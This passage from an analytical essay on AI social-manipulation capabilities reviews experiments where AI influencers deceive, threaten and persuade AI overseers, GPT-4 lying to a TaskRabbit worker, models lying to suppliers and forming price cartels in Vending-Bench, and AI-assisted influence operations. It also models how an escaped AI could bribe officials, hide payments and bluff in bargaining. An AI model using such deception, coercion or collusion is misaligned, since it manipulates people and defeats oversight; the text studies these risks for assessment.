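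In the coercion condition, argument nearly always accompanied the threats. Of the 943 approvals that followed a threat, 99.7% came at the overseer's first reply or after the influencer had also argued its case. More frequent threats didn't reliably win more approvals. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made a threat in these environments, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98% of its runs, yet both won approval in 18% of their coercion runs.

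The overseers never gave a threat as their reason for approving. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments alone may have persuaded them, or that they gave the overseers a face-saving way to give in to a threat. The same ambiguity would arise with people, since a blackmailed customs official would write on the release form that the paperwork was in order.

The research environment came closest to honest persuasion, because fabrication was rare there. Persuasion still led to a 21-point increase in the share of runs where the other agent substantially changed direction. But the influencer posed as an ordinary colleague while secretly trying to redirect the other agent's work. So even this environment didn't test persuasion without deception, though the influencer's individual claims may have been true.

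The experiment therefore supports a fairly modest form of separability. Telling an agent to deceive had a different average effect from telling it to persuade or coerce, and some models refused one instruction much more often than another. These differences are a good reason to report the three separately, but they aren't evidence that the models have three separate abilities, because each condition measured what happened after an instruction, and the influencers responded with a mixture of techniques. No model led consistently, either overall or at a single technique. The rankings changed with the target and the task, although the samples for individual pairs of models were too small to detect modest differences.

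The size of the effects is also uncertain. Baseline runs ended at the overseer's first decision, but an influencer could send up to four messages and keep trying after a rejection. By the overseer's first reply, deception raised approval by only 5 points, persuasion by 1.5 and coercion by 0.7. Some of the later gains may come simply from giving the overseer more chances to change its mind. This affects all three conditions, so it is a bigger problem for the absolute numbers than for the comparison between techniques.

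The results may not carry over to human overseers. The AI overseers had the relevant policy in front of them and no career to lose, and when they rejected a submission after a threat, they usually named the coercion and said it had no bearing on their assessment. A frightened accountant might find it much harder to disregard a threat. But she might also remember that a colleague told her something different last month, and that could make her better than the AI overseers at catching an inconsistent story.

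The influencers also didn't have to decide whether a lie was worth the risk, which is one of the four parts of lying to an overseer, because the researchers' prompts specified what to obtain and which technique to use. An AI with its own goals would have to make that decision, and it could choose badly even if it were good at the other three parts. For example, it could tell the accountant a consistent and believable lie about a payment she would have approved anyway, and lose her trust when she later discovered the lie.

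## Hiring and bribery as mixtures of persuasion and money

The AI could offer the accountant $5,000 to approve the payment instead of lying to her. The offer doesn't have to mislead her or wear her down. It resembles rational persuasion more than manipulation, because it gives her a reason to approve that she can weigh against her reasons for refusing. But the offer creates that reason by changing what will happen if she agrees, whereas persuasion usually points to reasons that already exist.

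### Offers and threats

Threats change the consequences too. Roughly, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she refuses, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she accepts. Someone is worse off only relative to a baseline, and philosophers have argued about the right one since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* distinguishes two baselines in Nozick's account, a predicted one (what would normally happen) and a moral one (what ought to happen).

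By both baselines, the customs official's first bribe is an offer, since refusing it leaves him where he was. The baselines conflict once the payments become regular. Suppose the AI has paid him $2,000 a month for a year, then tells him the money will stop unless he passes a riskier container. This is a threat by the predicted baseline, because he expected the money, but an offer to continue by the moral baseline, because nobody owes him bribes.

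In such conflicts Nozick uses the baseline the recipient would prefer, which makes this a threat. Alan Wertheimer favoured a moral baseline, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* adds that he allowed several, depending on what is at issue. Harry Frankfurt objected to relying on the normal course of events. In his example, from the course handout *Coercion* (2026), a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but is only making them a poorer offer.

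Some philosophers think that even a genuine offer can coerce. *Coercive Wage Offers* describes the dispute over whether employers coerce workers who have no good alternative to the job. Twentieth-century theorists mostly tied coercion to threats, which rules out coercive offers by definition, and others responded by defending the idea. The answer matters a great deal for whether an AI has wronged the people it hires, but less for assessing the AI's abilities, because it needs the same money and job advertisement either way.

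Theorists of power also separate payment from persuasion and force. In *The Anatomy of Power* (1983), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith distinguishes condign power, which works by punishment, from compensatory power, which works by reward, and conditioned power, which works by changing people's beliefs. Kenneth Boulding's *Three Faces of Power* (1989) similarly divides power into threats, exchange and integrative power, which rests on loyalty, respect and affection.

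Both men classified power by what motivates the target, which doesn't always match the ability the AI uses. If the AI promises the official $20,000 and never pays, he complies for a reward, but the AI only had to lie convincingly and needed no skill at earning money.

### What a bribe needs beyond a wage

Ordinary hiring takes little persuasion. A company that wants parcels delivered can advertise the job at a decent wage and wait for applications. Most people who see the advertisement ignore it, which does the company no harm. Workers know the law obliges the company to pay them, so they don't need to find it especially trustworthy. Persuasion matters more for hiring scarce specialists and keeping people who have other options.

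Bribery lacks most of the conveniences of hiring. The AI needs a willing official, and it can't advertise for one, because an honest official might call the police. A larger bribe won't reliably solve this, since an unusually generous stranger looks like an undercover investigator. Social modelling therefore helps most with working out who would accept a bribe.

Neither party to a bribe can enforce the deal in court. If the customs official takes the money and inspects the container anyway, the AI can't sue him, and he can't sue if the AI promises to pay later and doesn't. The AI could pay half beforehand and half afterward, or they could deal with each other repeatedly, so that whoever cheated would lose future business. Both also have to keep the bribe secret for years. An official who mentions it at dinner could expose the whole operation, whereas a delivery driver can talk about his job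 without harming his employer.

### Four ways to get the same task done

A simple calculation shows how money and other abilities can replace one another. Suppose a person accepts a task if

payment ≥ effort cost + (perceived chance of penalty × loss) − value seen in the task.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI wants a man to move a crate of export-controlled chips from a warehouse to a dock. He values his effort at $200, thinks he has a 10% chance of a penalty that would cost him $10,000, and sees no value in the task itself. His price is therefore $200 + $1,000 − $0, or $1,200.

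| Ability used | What changes | Lowest total payment |
|---|---|---|
| Paying | Nothing | $1,200 |
| Deception | He thinks the chance of a penalty is 1% | $200 + $100 = $300 |
| Persuasion | He sees $900 of value in the task | $200 + $1,000 − $900 = $300 |
| Planning | Ten people each do a harmless-looking $20 task | 10 × $20 = $200 |

The crate reaches the dock in all four cases, so the outcome doesn't show which ability the AI used. The same is true of a successful lie to an overseer. An AI with $1,200 to spare doesn't need to lie or persuade, but one with only $300 needs another ability to make up the difference.

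How well the abilities substitute for one another depends on the stakes. If the penalty would cost the mover $1,000,000, his price rises to $100,200. The same deception now saves the AI $90,000, while persuasion worth $900 barely matters. Some people would also want more money to do a task they think is wrong, and others would refuse any amount. A mover who would need $50,000 to overcome his conscience has a price of $51,200 in the original example.

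The planning row involves some deception. One worker might photograph the loading bay and another might print a label, and each task looks harmless because nobody tells the workers the overall plan. The work also can't always be divided. Only the official on duty can clear a container, so the AI can't split his job among several people.

The formula also leaves out what happens afterwards. Deception lowers the mover's estimate of the chance of a penalty, but the true chance may still be 10%. If the AI uses ten movers and their risks are independent, there is about a 65% chance that the authorities will catch at least one. A mover who learns that the AI lied to him about the risk has a good reason to cooperate with the police. One who knew the risk when he took the $1,200, or who believes in the cause, may be more loyal.

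### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

In the best-known case of an AI hiring someone, OpenAI's GPT-4 lied in 2023 to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. Vice reported that GPT-4 had "tricked, or actively deceived, a real human" to get a task done. *The TaskRabbit example*, a fuller record published later by the evaluators, ARC Evals, shows that payment played a much larger part than in Vice's account and that humans helped the model a great deal.

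The researchers prompted GPT-4 with the overall goal of acquiring resources, copying itself and adapting to new challenges, which *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls autonomous replication and adaptation. They also told it to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. They supplied a TaskRabbit account, a debit card with $250 on it and the false name Mary Brown. One researcher acted as GPT-4's web browser, typing and clicking as it instructed, and was "fairly forgiving" when the instructions were ambiguous.

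GPT-4 wrote a clear description of the job and offered $20. The worker accepted and asked a practical question about the email address. About 15 minutes after the chat began, he reported that the account was ready. GPT-4 had not yet told him any lie of its own, although he presumably thought he was working for a woman called Mary.

GPT-4 then tried to log in and got another CAPTCHA. It planned to hand the puzzle to another copy of itself, which would not have helped. The researcher replaced this plan with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 asked him, and he solved one. When the website required a second, he jokingly asked whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should hide that it was one and make up an excuse, and told him it had a vision impairment. He solved the second puzzle too, but the answer arrived too late to work, and the researcher ended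 the run.

The run is good evidence that GPT-4 could write a job description and invent a plausible excuse without being told to lie at that moment, but weak evidence that the worker helped because of the lie. He had finished the paid job and solved an extra puzzle before he heard it, and he might have solved the second extra puzzle anyway. ARC Evals had allowed humans to help the model in order to explore abilities just beyond its reach. In the later tests by Kinniment and colleagues, humans intervened only to get around refusals, never to help a stuck agent.

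### AI agents as employers

An AI agent no longer needs a researcher to show it where to find workers, because RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people for physical tasks, opened on 1 February 2026. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, people list their skills and hourly rates and receive cryptocurrency for completed jobs. The company's own profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator describes live deployments, including data collection for robotics companies and an AI-managed laundromat.

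Willing workers seem easy to find, though the figures are unreliable. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives RentAHuman's own count of more than 776,000 sign-ups. Early in the year the platform claimed over 70,000, but Landes reported in *Rent-a-Human* that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. He also described a $40 parcel pickup that drew 30 applicants but remained undone. An Ars Technica reporter earned nothing in two days on the platform (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026).

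The parcel errand seems to have lacked management rather than persuasion. Thirty people had already agreed in principle, but someone still had to choose one of them, give clear instructions and check that the parcel arrived.

The start-up Andon Labs, which tests AI agents on real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card and told it to open a profitable store. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, advertised on a jobs site, interviewed applicants by video call and hired two people for the shop in San Francisco. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna did not tell them at the start of the interviews that an AI would be their only boss, but when one of them asked whether he would speak to a human during the process, it truthfully said no.

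Luna then forgot to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find a worker at the last minute. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that, months later, Luna lost track of its own attendance policy while an employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissing him only after Andon Labs asked it to look up the policy, and humans carried out the dismissal.

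Recruiting was apparently the easier part of being an employer, but Luna didn't need to win much trust. Andon Labs signed the lease, formally employed the staff and guaranteed their pay, so applicants who doubted Luna could still rely on a company and the courts. An AI that had escaped its developers would have to offer similar assurances through a front company or a human accomplice, or pay people enough to take the job without them.

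### Lying and colluding for profit

A business agent can also make money through deception. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates prices by email and handles complaints. Under its instructions, only its final bank balance counts.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) found that all three models lied to suppliers. It counted a false price as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had requested and failed to get, and the rival matched the false price.

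This is the payment example with the roles reversed. A lie saved the model 35 cents on every soda, but the averages over six solo runs show that lying wasn't necessary for high profits.

| Model | Average final balance | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |

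Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, which makes it hard to infer deceptive skill from profit. Comparing models can't show how much lying added to profits, because the models also differ in planning and bargaining. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same model with and without permission to lie.

In a multiplayer version, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. As with bribes, nobody enforced these deals, and the models often cheated. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 broke eleven truces, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes GPT-5.6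 Sol suggesting a minimum price and soon selling below it.

Opus 5 also paid its customers only $8.54 in refunds over the six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests had no clear penalty, which was true in the simulation, where complaints to management got only an automatic reply. A real shop that did this would probably face chargebacks and angry reviews, so the benchmark may exaggerate how profitable dishonesty is. Misconduct can also change quickly between versions. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, though it still lied to suppliers.

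Models have done worse with real customers. In Project Vend, an experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a Claude model ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the model lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees goad it into steep discounts. Another machine that Andon Labs helped set up went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* journalists talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

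### How far money can replace persuasion

A participant in the 2014 reading group on *Superintelligence* thought that plenty of money could probably make up for having only human-level social skill when recruiting AI researchers. Later experience supports this for small, legal tasks. GPT-4 got its account by paying $20 and sending a polite message, and Luna hired staff for a shop by posting a job advertisement.

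Large payments, however, leave traces. Banks, tax authorities and auditors look for unexplained money, and colleagues may notice if a customs official who is behind on his mortgage buys a boat. Splitting a payment doesn't necessarily help, because American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and breaking up a sum to avoid the report is itself a crime. Persuasion also leaves traces in emails and chat logs, but few institutions routinely search those for an AI's influence.

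This reply is much stronger against bribery than against hiring. A company can pay five hundred researchers generous salaries without prompting an investigation. JURIST notes that the agents on RentAHuman usually work for a company or a developer, so their payments come from somebody's legitimate account. A misaligned AI in that position could openly hire people for work that looked useful to its employer and would need to hide only the work's real purpose.

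An AI with money also still needs social skill. The journalists who emptied the vending machine did so by persuading the AI that ran it, without having to outspend it. A richer AI that was just as easy to persuade would have had more to give away.

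## Propaganda as a mixture of message, money and organisation

A bribe wins over one official at a time. If the AI wanted to abolish export licences for chips, it might have to win a referendum, and it couldn't secretly pay millions of voters. It could instead use propaganda, which is organised communication meant to move a large audience toward the sender's aims.

How many people a campaign wins over depends on how many it reaches, how far the message moves them and how long the change lasts. Roughly,

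people won over = audience × share reached × share moved × share who stay moved.

Suppose an AI reaches 20% of 10 million voters, or 2 million people. Its message changes the minds of 5% of them, or 100,000, and half of those, or 50,000, still hold the new view on polling day.

Because the terms multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the total. The AI could write a message that persuades 10% of people instead of 5%, or it could buy enough advertising to reach 40% of voters, and either change would persuade 100,000 people. The formula is crude because the terms can affect one another. People may share a message that persuades them, so a better message could also reach more people for free.

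Still, reach can usually be increased much more than persuasiveness. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that high-exposure content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. If so, an average message with a huge audience will generally have more effect overall than a very persuasive one with a typical audience.

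### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how far AI can persuade people once it has their attention. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations.

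In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, shifted agreement by about 13 points relative to the control group, more than any group of humans did.

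| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random crowd workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice; typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | About 8 paid hours of research on issues they chose | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
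| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a tool built around the AI that beat them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

All but the random crowd workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the AI's lead. But that lead is small compared with differences in reach. The AI moved people less than three times as far as untrained crowd workers did, whereas a popular social media account can easily have a hundred times the audience of an obscure one.

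The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also change what people do with their money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. People gave about 21 pence more than the control group after talking to the AI and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser. A pound is a small stake, so the result is only weak evidence about large donations or votes.

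The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from writing a lot very quickly. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and across the human and AI groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how much people changed their minds. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

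This result fits slightly awkwardly with Bostrom's description of social manipulation, which emphasises psychological modelling and rhetoric. At human speed, the AI was about as persuasive as very well-prepared humans, so its advantage seems to come more from how much it can produce than from insight into people. Bostrom classifies abilities by task, so the extra persuasion still counts as social manipulation. But much of it would disappear in a campaign of one-line social media comments, which have no room for 37 claims.

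The change also mostly wore off. The researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a new donation decision, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. If opinions in the referendum example faded at the AI's rate, only about 14,000 of the 100,000 people moved would stay won over, instead of 50,000. This is a rough estimate, because an average shift on a scale isn't a count of people. A campaign could contact people again just before the vote, but it would have to pay to reach them twice.

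### The price of a persuaded voter

Participants in these experiments were paid about £12 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation cost about £2.80 in wages. Talking to 2 million voters on the same terms would cost about £5.6 million, excluding the cost of running the AI.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, account for this problem in their estimates. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they separate receiving a message from accepting it. They first measured acceptance in two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. One compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was still about 5 points five weeks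 later. The other experiment compared a chatbot with real campaign advertisements on three issues, and again the chatbot was no more persuasive.

These chatbots ran on older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their instructions emphasised listening and building rapport. The median chatbot wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, about as many as the AI in the later British experiments wrote in a single message. This fits the idea that the volume of text explains much of AI's advantage, although the studies differ in too many ways to settle it.

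Chen and colleagues ran advertisements on Meta's platforms to find out what it costs to get people to talk to a chatbot, with and without a $1 payment. They also measured the cost of conversations on Prolific, a website that recruits paid survey participants, and estimated the cost of YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. They calculated the cost per persuaded voter by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the lasting effect on that person.

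| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 percentage points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 percentage points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific participants | $2.39 | 5 percentage points | $48 |

Running the chatbot accounted for only about five cents of the $3.68, and the rest was spent on getting people's attention. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would halve the $74, but so would halving the cost of finding people.

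I wouldn't put much weight on the chatbots' apparent advantage over advertising. The researchers assumed that a real advertisement keeps only 1% of the effect it has in a survey, the lowest figure any of their 12 experts gave, while a real chatbot conversation keeps 100%. The median expert's estimate for advertisements was 14%, which would cut their cost per persuaded voter to about $7. If advertisements kept just over 2% of their effect and the chatbot figures stayed the same, advertisements would be cheaper than every chatbot method.

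The number of conversations an AI can buy is also limited. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for an estimated 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering payment, only 73 sent the chatbot two or more messages. Showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce an estimated 57,000 votes. To gain more, an AI would have to find people some other way, such as by joining conversations they were already having.

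### Influence operations run with AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation that sold political influence to clients in several countries and used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook. Claude wrote replies and kept each account's political persona consistent. It also decided when an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a real user's post.

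The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of the content went viral. This wasn't necessarily a failure, because the operator apparently wanted steady, moderate-sounding engagement rather than virality. Anthropic reports contact with users, but we can't tell from that whether anyone changed their mind.

Developers often use the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, to rate how far such campaigns have spread. A Category One campaign is active on a single platform and shows no sign of spreading beyond it. In Category Two, the content appears in several places but doesn't reach real communities, and in Category Three there are some signs that it does. The highest-rated case below is in Category Four because mass media carried its content.

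This section's cases come from three 2026 reports: Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, and OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*.

| Operation | What the AI model did | How the content reached people | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign against American technology policy | Wrote comments, drew cartoons, edited work reports | Fake X accounts | One |
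| French advertising agency with clients on various political sides | Wrote and rewrote articles | About 70 fake news sites and over 250 fake commenters | Two |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Built voter-targeting and account-management software, rewrote news | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| Fake Russian-run think tank | Wrote promotional posts and replies | Social media, plus Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each | Three (lower end) |
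| Pro-Russian campaign in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |

The ratings correspond much more closely to the means of distribution than to the amount of AI work. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but drew little visible engagement. The African campaign had a radio station, which the Russian mercenary company Wagner Group had created and funded in 2017, years before Claude existed, according to an investigation by the project All Eyes On Wagner that Anthropic cites. Claude helped fill the station's airtime and score its employees' articles, but the audience came from that earlier investment.

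OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) allows a closer comparison because it covers AI-written posts from the same batch. Some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

These findings don't show that AI propaganda is harmless. The reports cover only operations that developers caught, and Anthropic stopped several before they could build an audience. Operators who run open models on their own computers never appear in a developer's logs, and OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises such models. The Breakout Scale measures spread rather than persuasion, so a campaign in Category Four may have persuaded very few of the people it reached.

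### What a persuasion test would detect

Writing the message is social manipulation, and so is judging which real users would respond to it. Choosing targets is strategizing, and paying to reach more people falls under economic productivity. Keeping a thousand accounts logged in is mostly logistics, which no superpower covers neatly, although it needs some of the same technical skills as hacking.

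Concealment is harder to classify because a campaign has to fool both readers and the platforms' detection systems. The operators of the platform aimed at Malaysia made new accounts behave normally for a while before using them and regularly changed their internet addresses, which takes technical knowledge but hardly any understanding of people. Fooling readers can be just as mechanical. The fake think tank made itself look authoritative by copying real scholarship, and when OpenAI checked 36 of its articles, it found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet.

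A persuasion test usually measures only one term of the formula, the share moved, among people whose attention the researchers have already paid for. Suppose one AI moves 5% of the people it talks to and can reach 20% of the 10 million voters, while another moves 10% but can reach only 1%. If half the changes last, the first AI wins over 50,000 people and the second 5,000. The second would score twice as high on the test, even though its campaign has a tenth of the effect.

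The test is much more informative about a chatbot that people already consult. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If such a chatbot began steering its users toward a political goal, it wouldn't need to buy attention or run fake accounts, and it could talk to the same people repeatedly. A high score for such a chatbot would be a serious warning, provided it used similar methods outside the test.

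A persuasion score would probably reveal little about covert campaigns on social media. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that operators combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models at different stages, so testing one model may capture only part of the operation. Investigators usually need evidence of coordination. In the French case, the fake newsrooms published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another, and Anthropic used shared hosting to link about 70 of the sites to a single operator.

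## Strategizing and the negotiation of alliances

With the right allies, the AI might get export licences for chips abolished without winning a referendum. It might need, for example, the support of the trade minister and the leader of the dockworkers' union. Deciding whom to approach, in which order and with what offer is strategizing, while getting each of them to agree is social manipulation.

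The order in which an AI approaches potential allies can greatly affect its chance of winning them all over. In an example with invented numbers, a union leader has a 60% chance of agreeing if the AI approaches him first. A minister has only a 10% chance if the AI starts with her, because she fears a strike. The union leader's agreement raises the minister's chance to 70%, and hers raises his to 90%. The AI therefore has a 42% chance of winning over both if it starts with the union leader, but only a 9% chance if it starts with the minister.

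Starting with the union leader gives the AI a 42% chance of winning over both (0.6 × 0.7), while starting with the minister gives it 9% (0.1 × 0.9). The AI is equally good at talking to people in both cases. To do as well by starting with the minister, it would have to raise her initial chance of agreeing from 10% to about 47%.

A refusal can also set a plan back by more than the loss of one ally. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that trying to win over someone who turns out to be hard to persuade may leak part of the plan.

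### Whether modelling people is enough to persuade them

The AI can choose the better order only if it knows that the minister fears a strike. Bostrom puts forecasting under strategizing and psychological modelling under social manipulation, and predicting the minister's reaction seems to be both. So a planner that models people well might already have most of what it needs to persuade them. If it could predict how the minister would respond to any message, it could compare a thousand drafts and send the one with the best predicted result.

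Real models can be good at a much narrower kind of planning around beliefs. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can change what characters believe without talking to them. The model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. For example, it could make Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen by letting her see it there, sending her away and then moving it.

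GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. The models and the humans all did worse when the goal involved a false belief. The tasks test influence through planning alone. The characters believe whatever they see and have no wishes of their own, so a model could get a perfect score without being able to persuade someone who is reluctant.

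A model can also be persuasive without this kind of planning. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which a persuader reveals facts about three policy proposals to get a target to choose one of them. The target starts out missing four of the nine relevant facts. It will choose the persuader's proposal if it learns a particular two of the four, but a different one if it learns them all. A persuader who can't see what the target knows and wants therefore has to ask before deciding what to reveal.

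The target in the first experiment was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, gave no information unless asked, and always chose the best proposal based on the information it had.

| Persuader | Success when the target's knowledge and values were shown | Success when they were hidden |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 (2025) | 65% | 6% |
| Humans | 22% | 29% |

When the information was hidden, o3 did no better than a persuader who revealed facts at random. It asked fewer questions than the humans and revealed about twice as many facts.

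Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with human targets, and o3 out-persuaded the human persuaders. Its lead was statistically significant only when it could see what the target knew and wanted. The samples were fairly small, partly because the researchers discarded 182 of the 413 games in one experiment because the targets' initial choices didn't fit the values assigned to them.

These results suggest that an AI can persuade people without planning carefully around what they think, perhaps because people respond to rhetoric and volunteer information. They are weaker evidence that o3 can't plan this way, since Moore and colleagues accept that poor memory or the program's unhelpfulness could explain o3's failure. But an AI that reveals facts indiscriminately would probably be a bad go-between for the union leader and the minister, because a fact that reassures one of them could put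 off the other.

### Dividing the gains

Allies also have to agree on how to divide the gains. Suppose the AI and a chip manufacturer would together gain 100 from abolishing the licences. If they fail to agree, the AI gets a fallback value of 20 by some other route, and the manufacturer gets a fallback value of 30.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a standard solution to such problems in 1950. It selects the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If the AI's share is x, the product is

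(x − 20) × (100 − x − 30),

which is largest when x is 45. More simply, each side gets its fallback plus half of what remains. Subtracting both fallbacks from 100 leaves 50, so the AI gets 20 + 25 = 45 and the manufacturer gets 30 + 25 = 55.

The AI could raise its share to 55 in at least four ways.

| What the AI does | Total to divide | AI's fallback | Manufacturer's fallback | AI's share | Manufacturer's share |
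|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| Gets a better offer from a rival manufacturer | 100 | 40 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| Invents that offer | 100 | 20, but the manufacturer believes 40 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| Wins over the manufacturer's other potential ally | 100 | 20 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| Finds a plan that is worth more | 120 | 20 | 30 | 55 | 65 |

A share of 55 therefore doesn't show whether the AI used leverage, deception or good planning. The difference matters to the manufacturer, which gains from a better plan and loses in the other cases.

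Leverage and deception also differ if the manufacturer checks the offer, because a phone call to the rival would confirm a genuine offer but expose an invented one. How much the AI loses when caught lying depends on the manufacturer's reaction. If the manufacturer insists on the honest split, the AI gets 45, the same as if it hadn't lied. If the manufacturer walks away, the AI gets only 20. In that case, if the manufacturer checks with probability p, the lie is worth 55 − 35p on average, which beats the honest 45 only if p is below about 29%.

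The AI can also exaggerate too much. If it claims a fallback of 75, the two fallbacks add up to 105 and the manufacturer will conclude that no deal is possible. When the talks fail, the AI gets only its real fallback of 20, whereas an AI that really could get 75 elsewhere would lose nothing.

Nash's solution assumes that both sides know each other's fallbacks and bargain equally well. It therefore leaves out skills such as knowing when to settle, which the influencers in Smith and colleagues' scheduling experiment often lacked.

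### Cicero's planner and its messages

The board game Diplomacy tests both planning and persuasion. Seven players compete for territories called supply centres. Each turn they negotiate in private and then all move at once. A player's units can support another player's attack, so allies are valuable, but the rules don't require players to keep their promises.

In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a program that played Diplomacy against people and negotiated with them in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes a system with separate parts for planning and talking. The planner predicts the other players' moves from the board and the conversation so far, and chooses Cicero's own. For each conversation partner, it also picks, from the moves that partner might plausibly make, the one that would help Cicero most.

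A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games then turns both sets of moves into a message, such as a request for support in a particular territory. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would lower Cicero's expected score, for example by warning another player of an attack.

To predict the other players, the planner assumes that each of them maximises

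expected score − λ × distance from typical human play.

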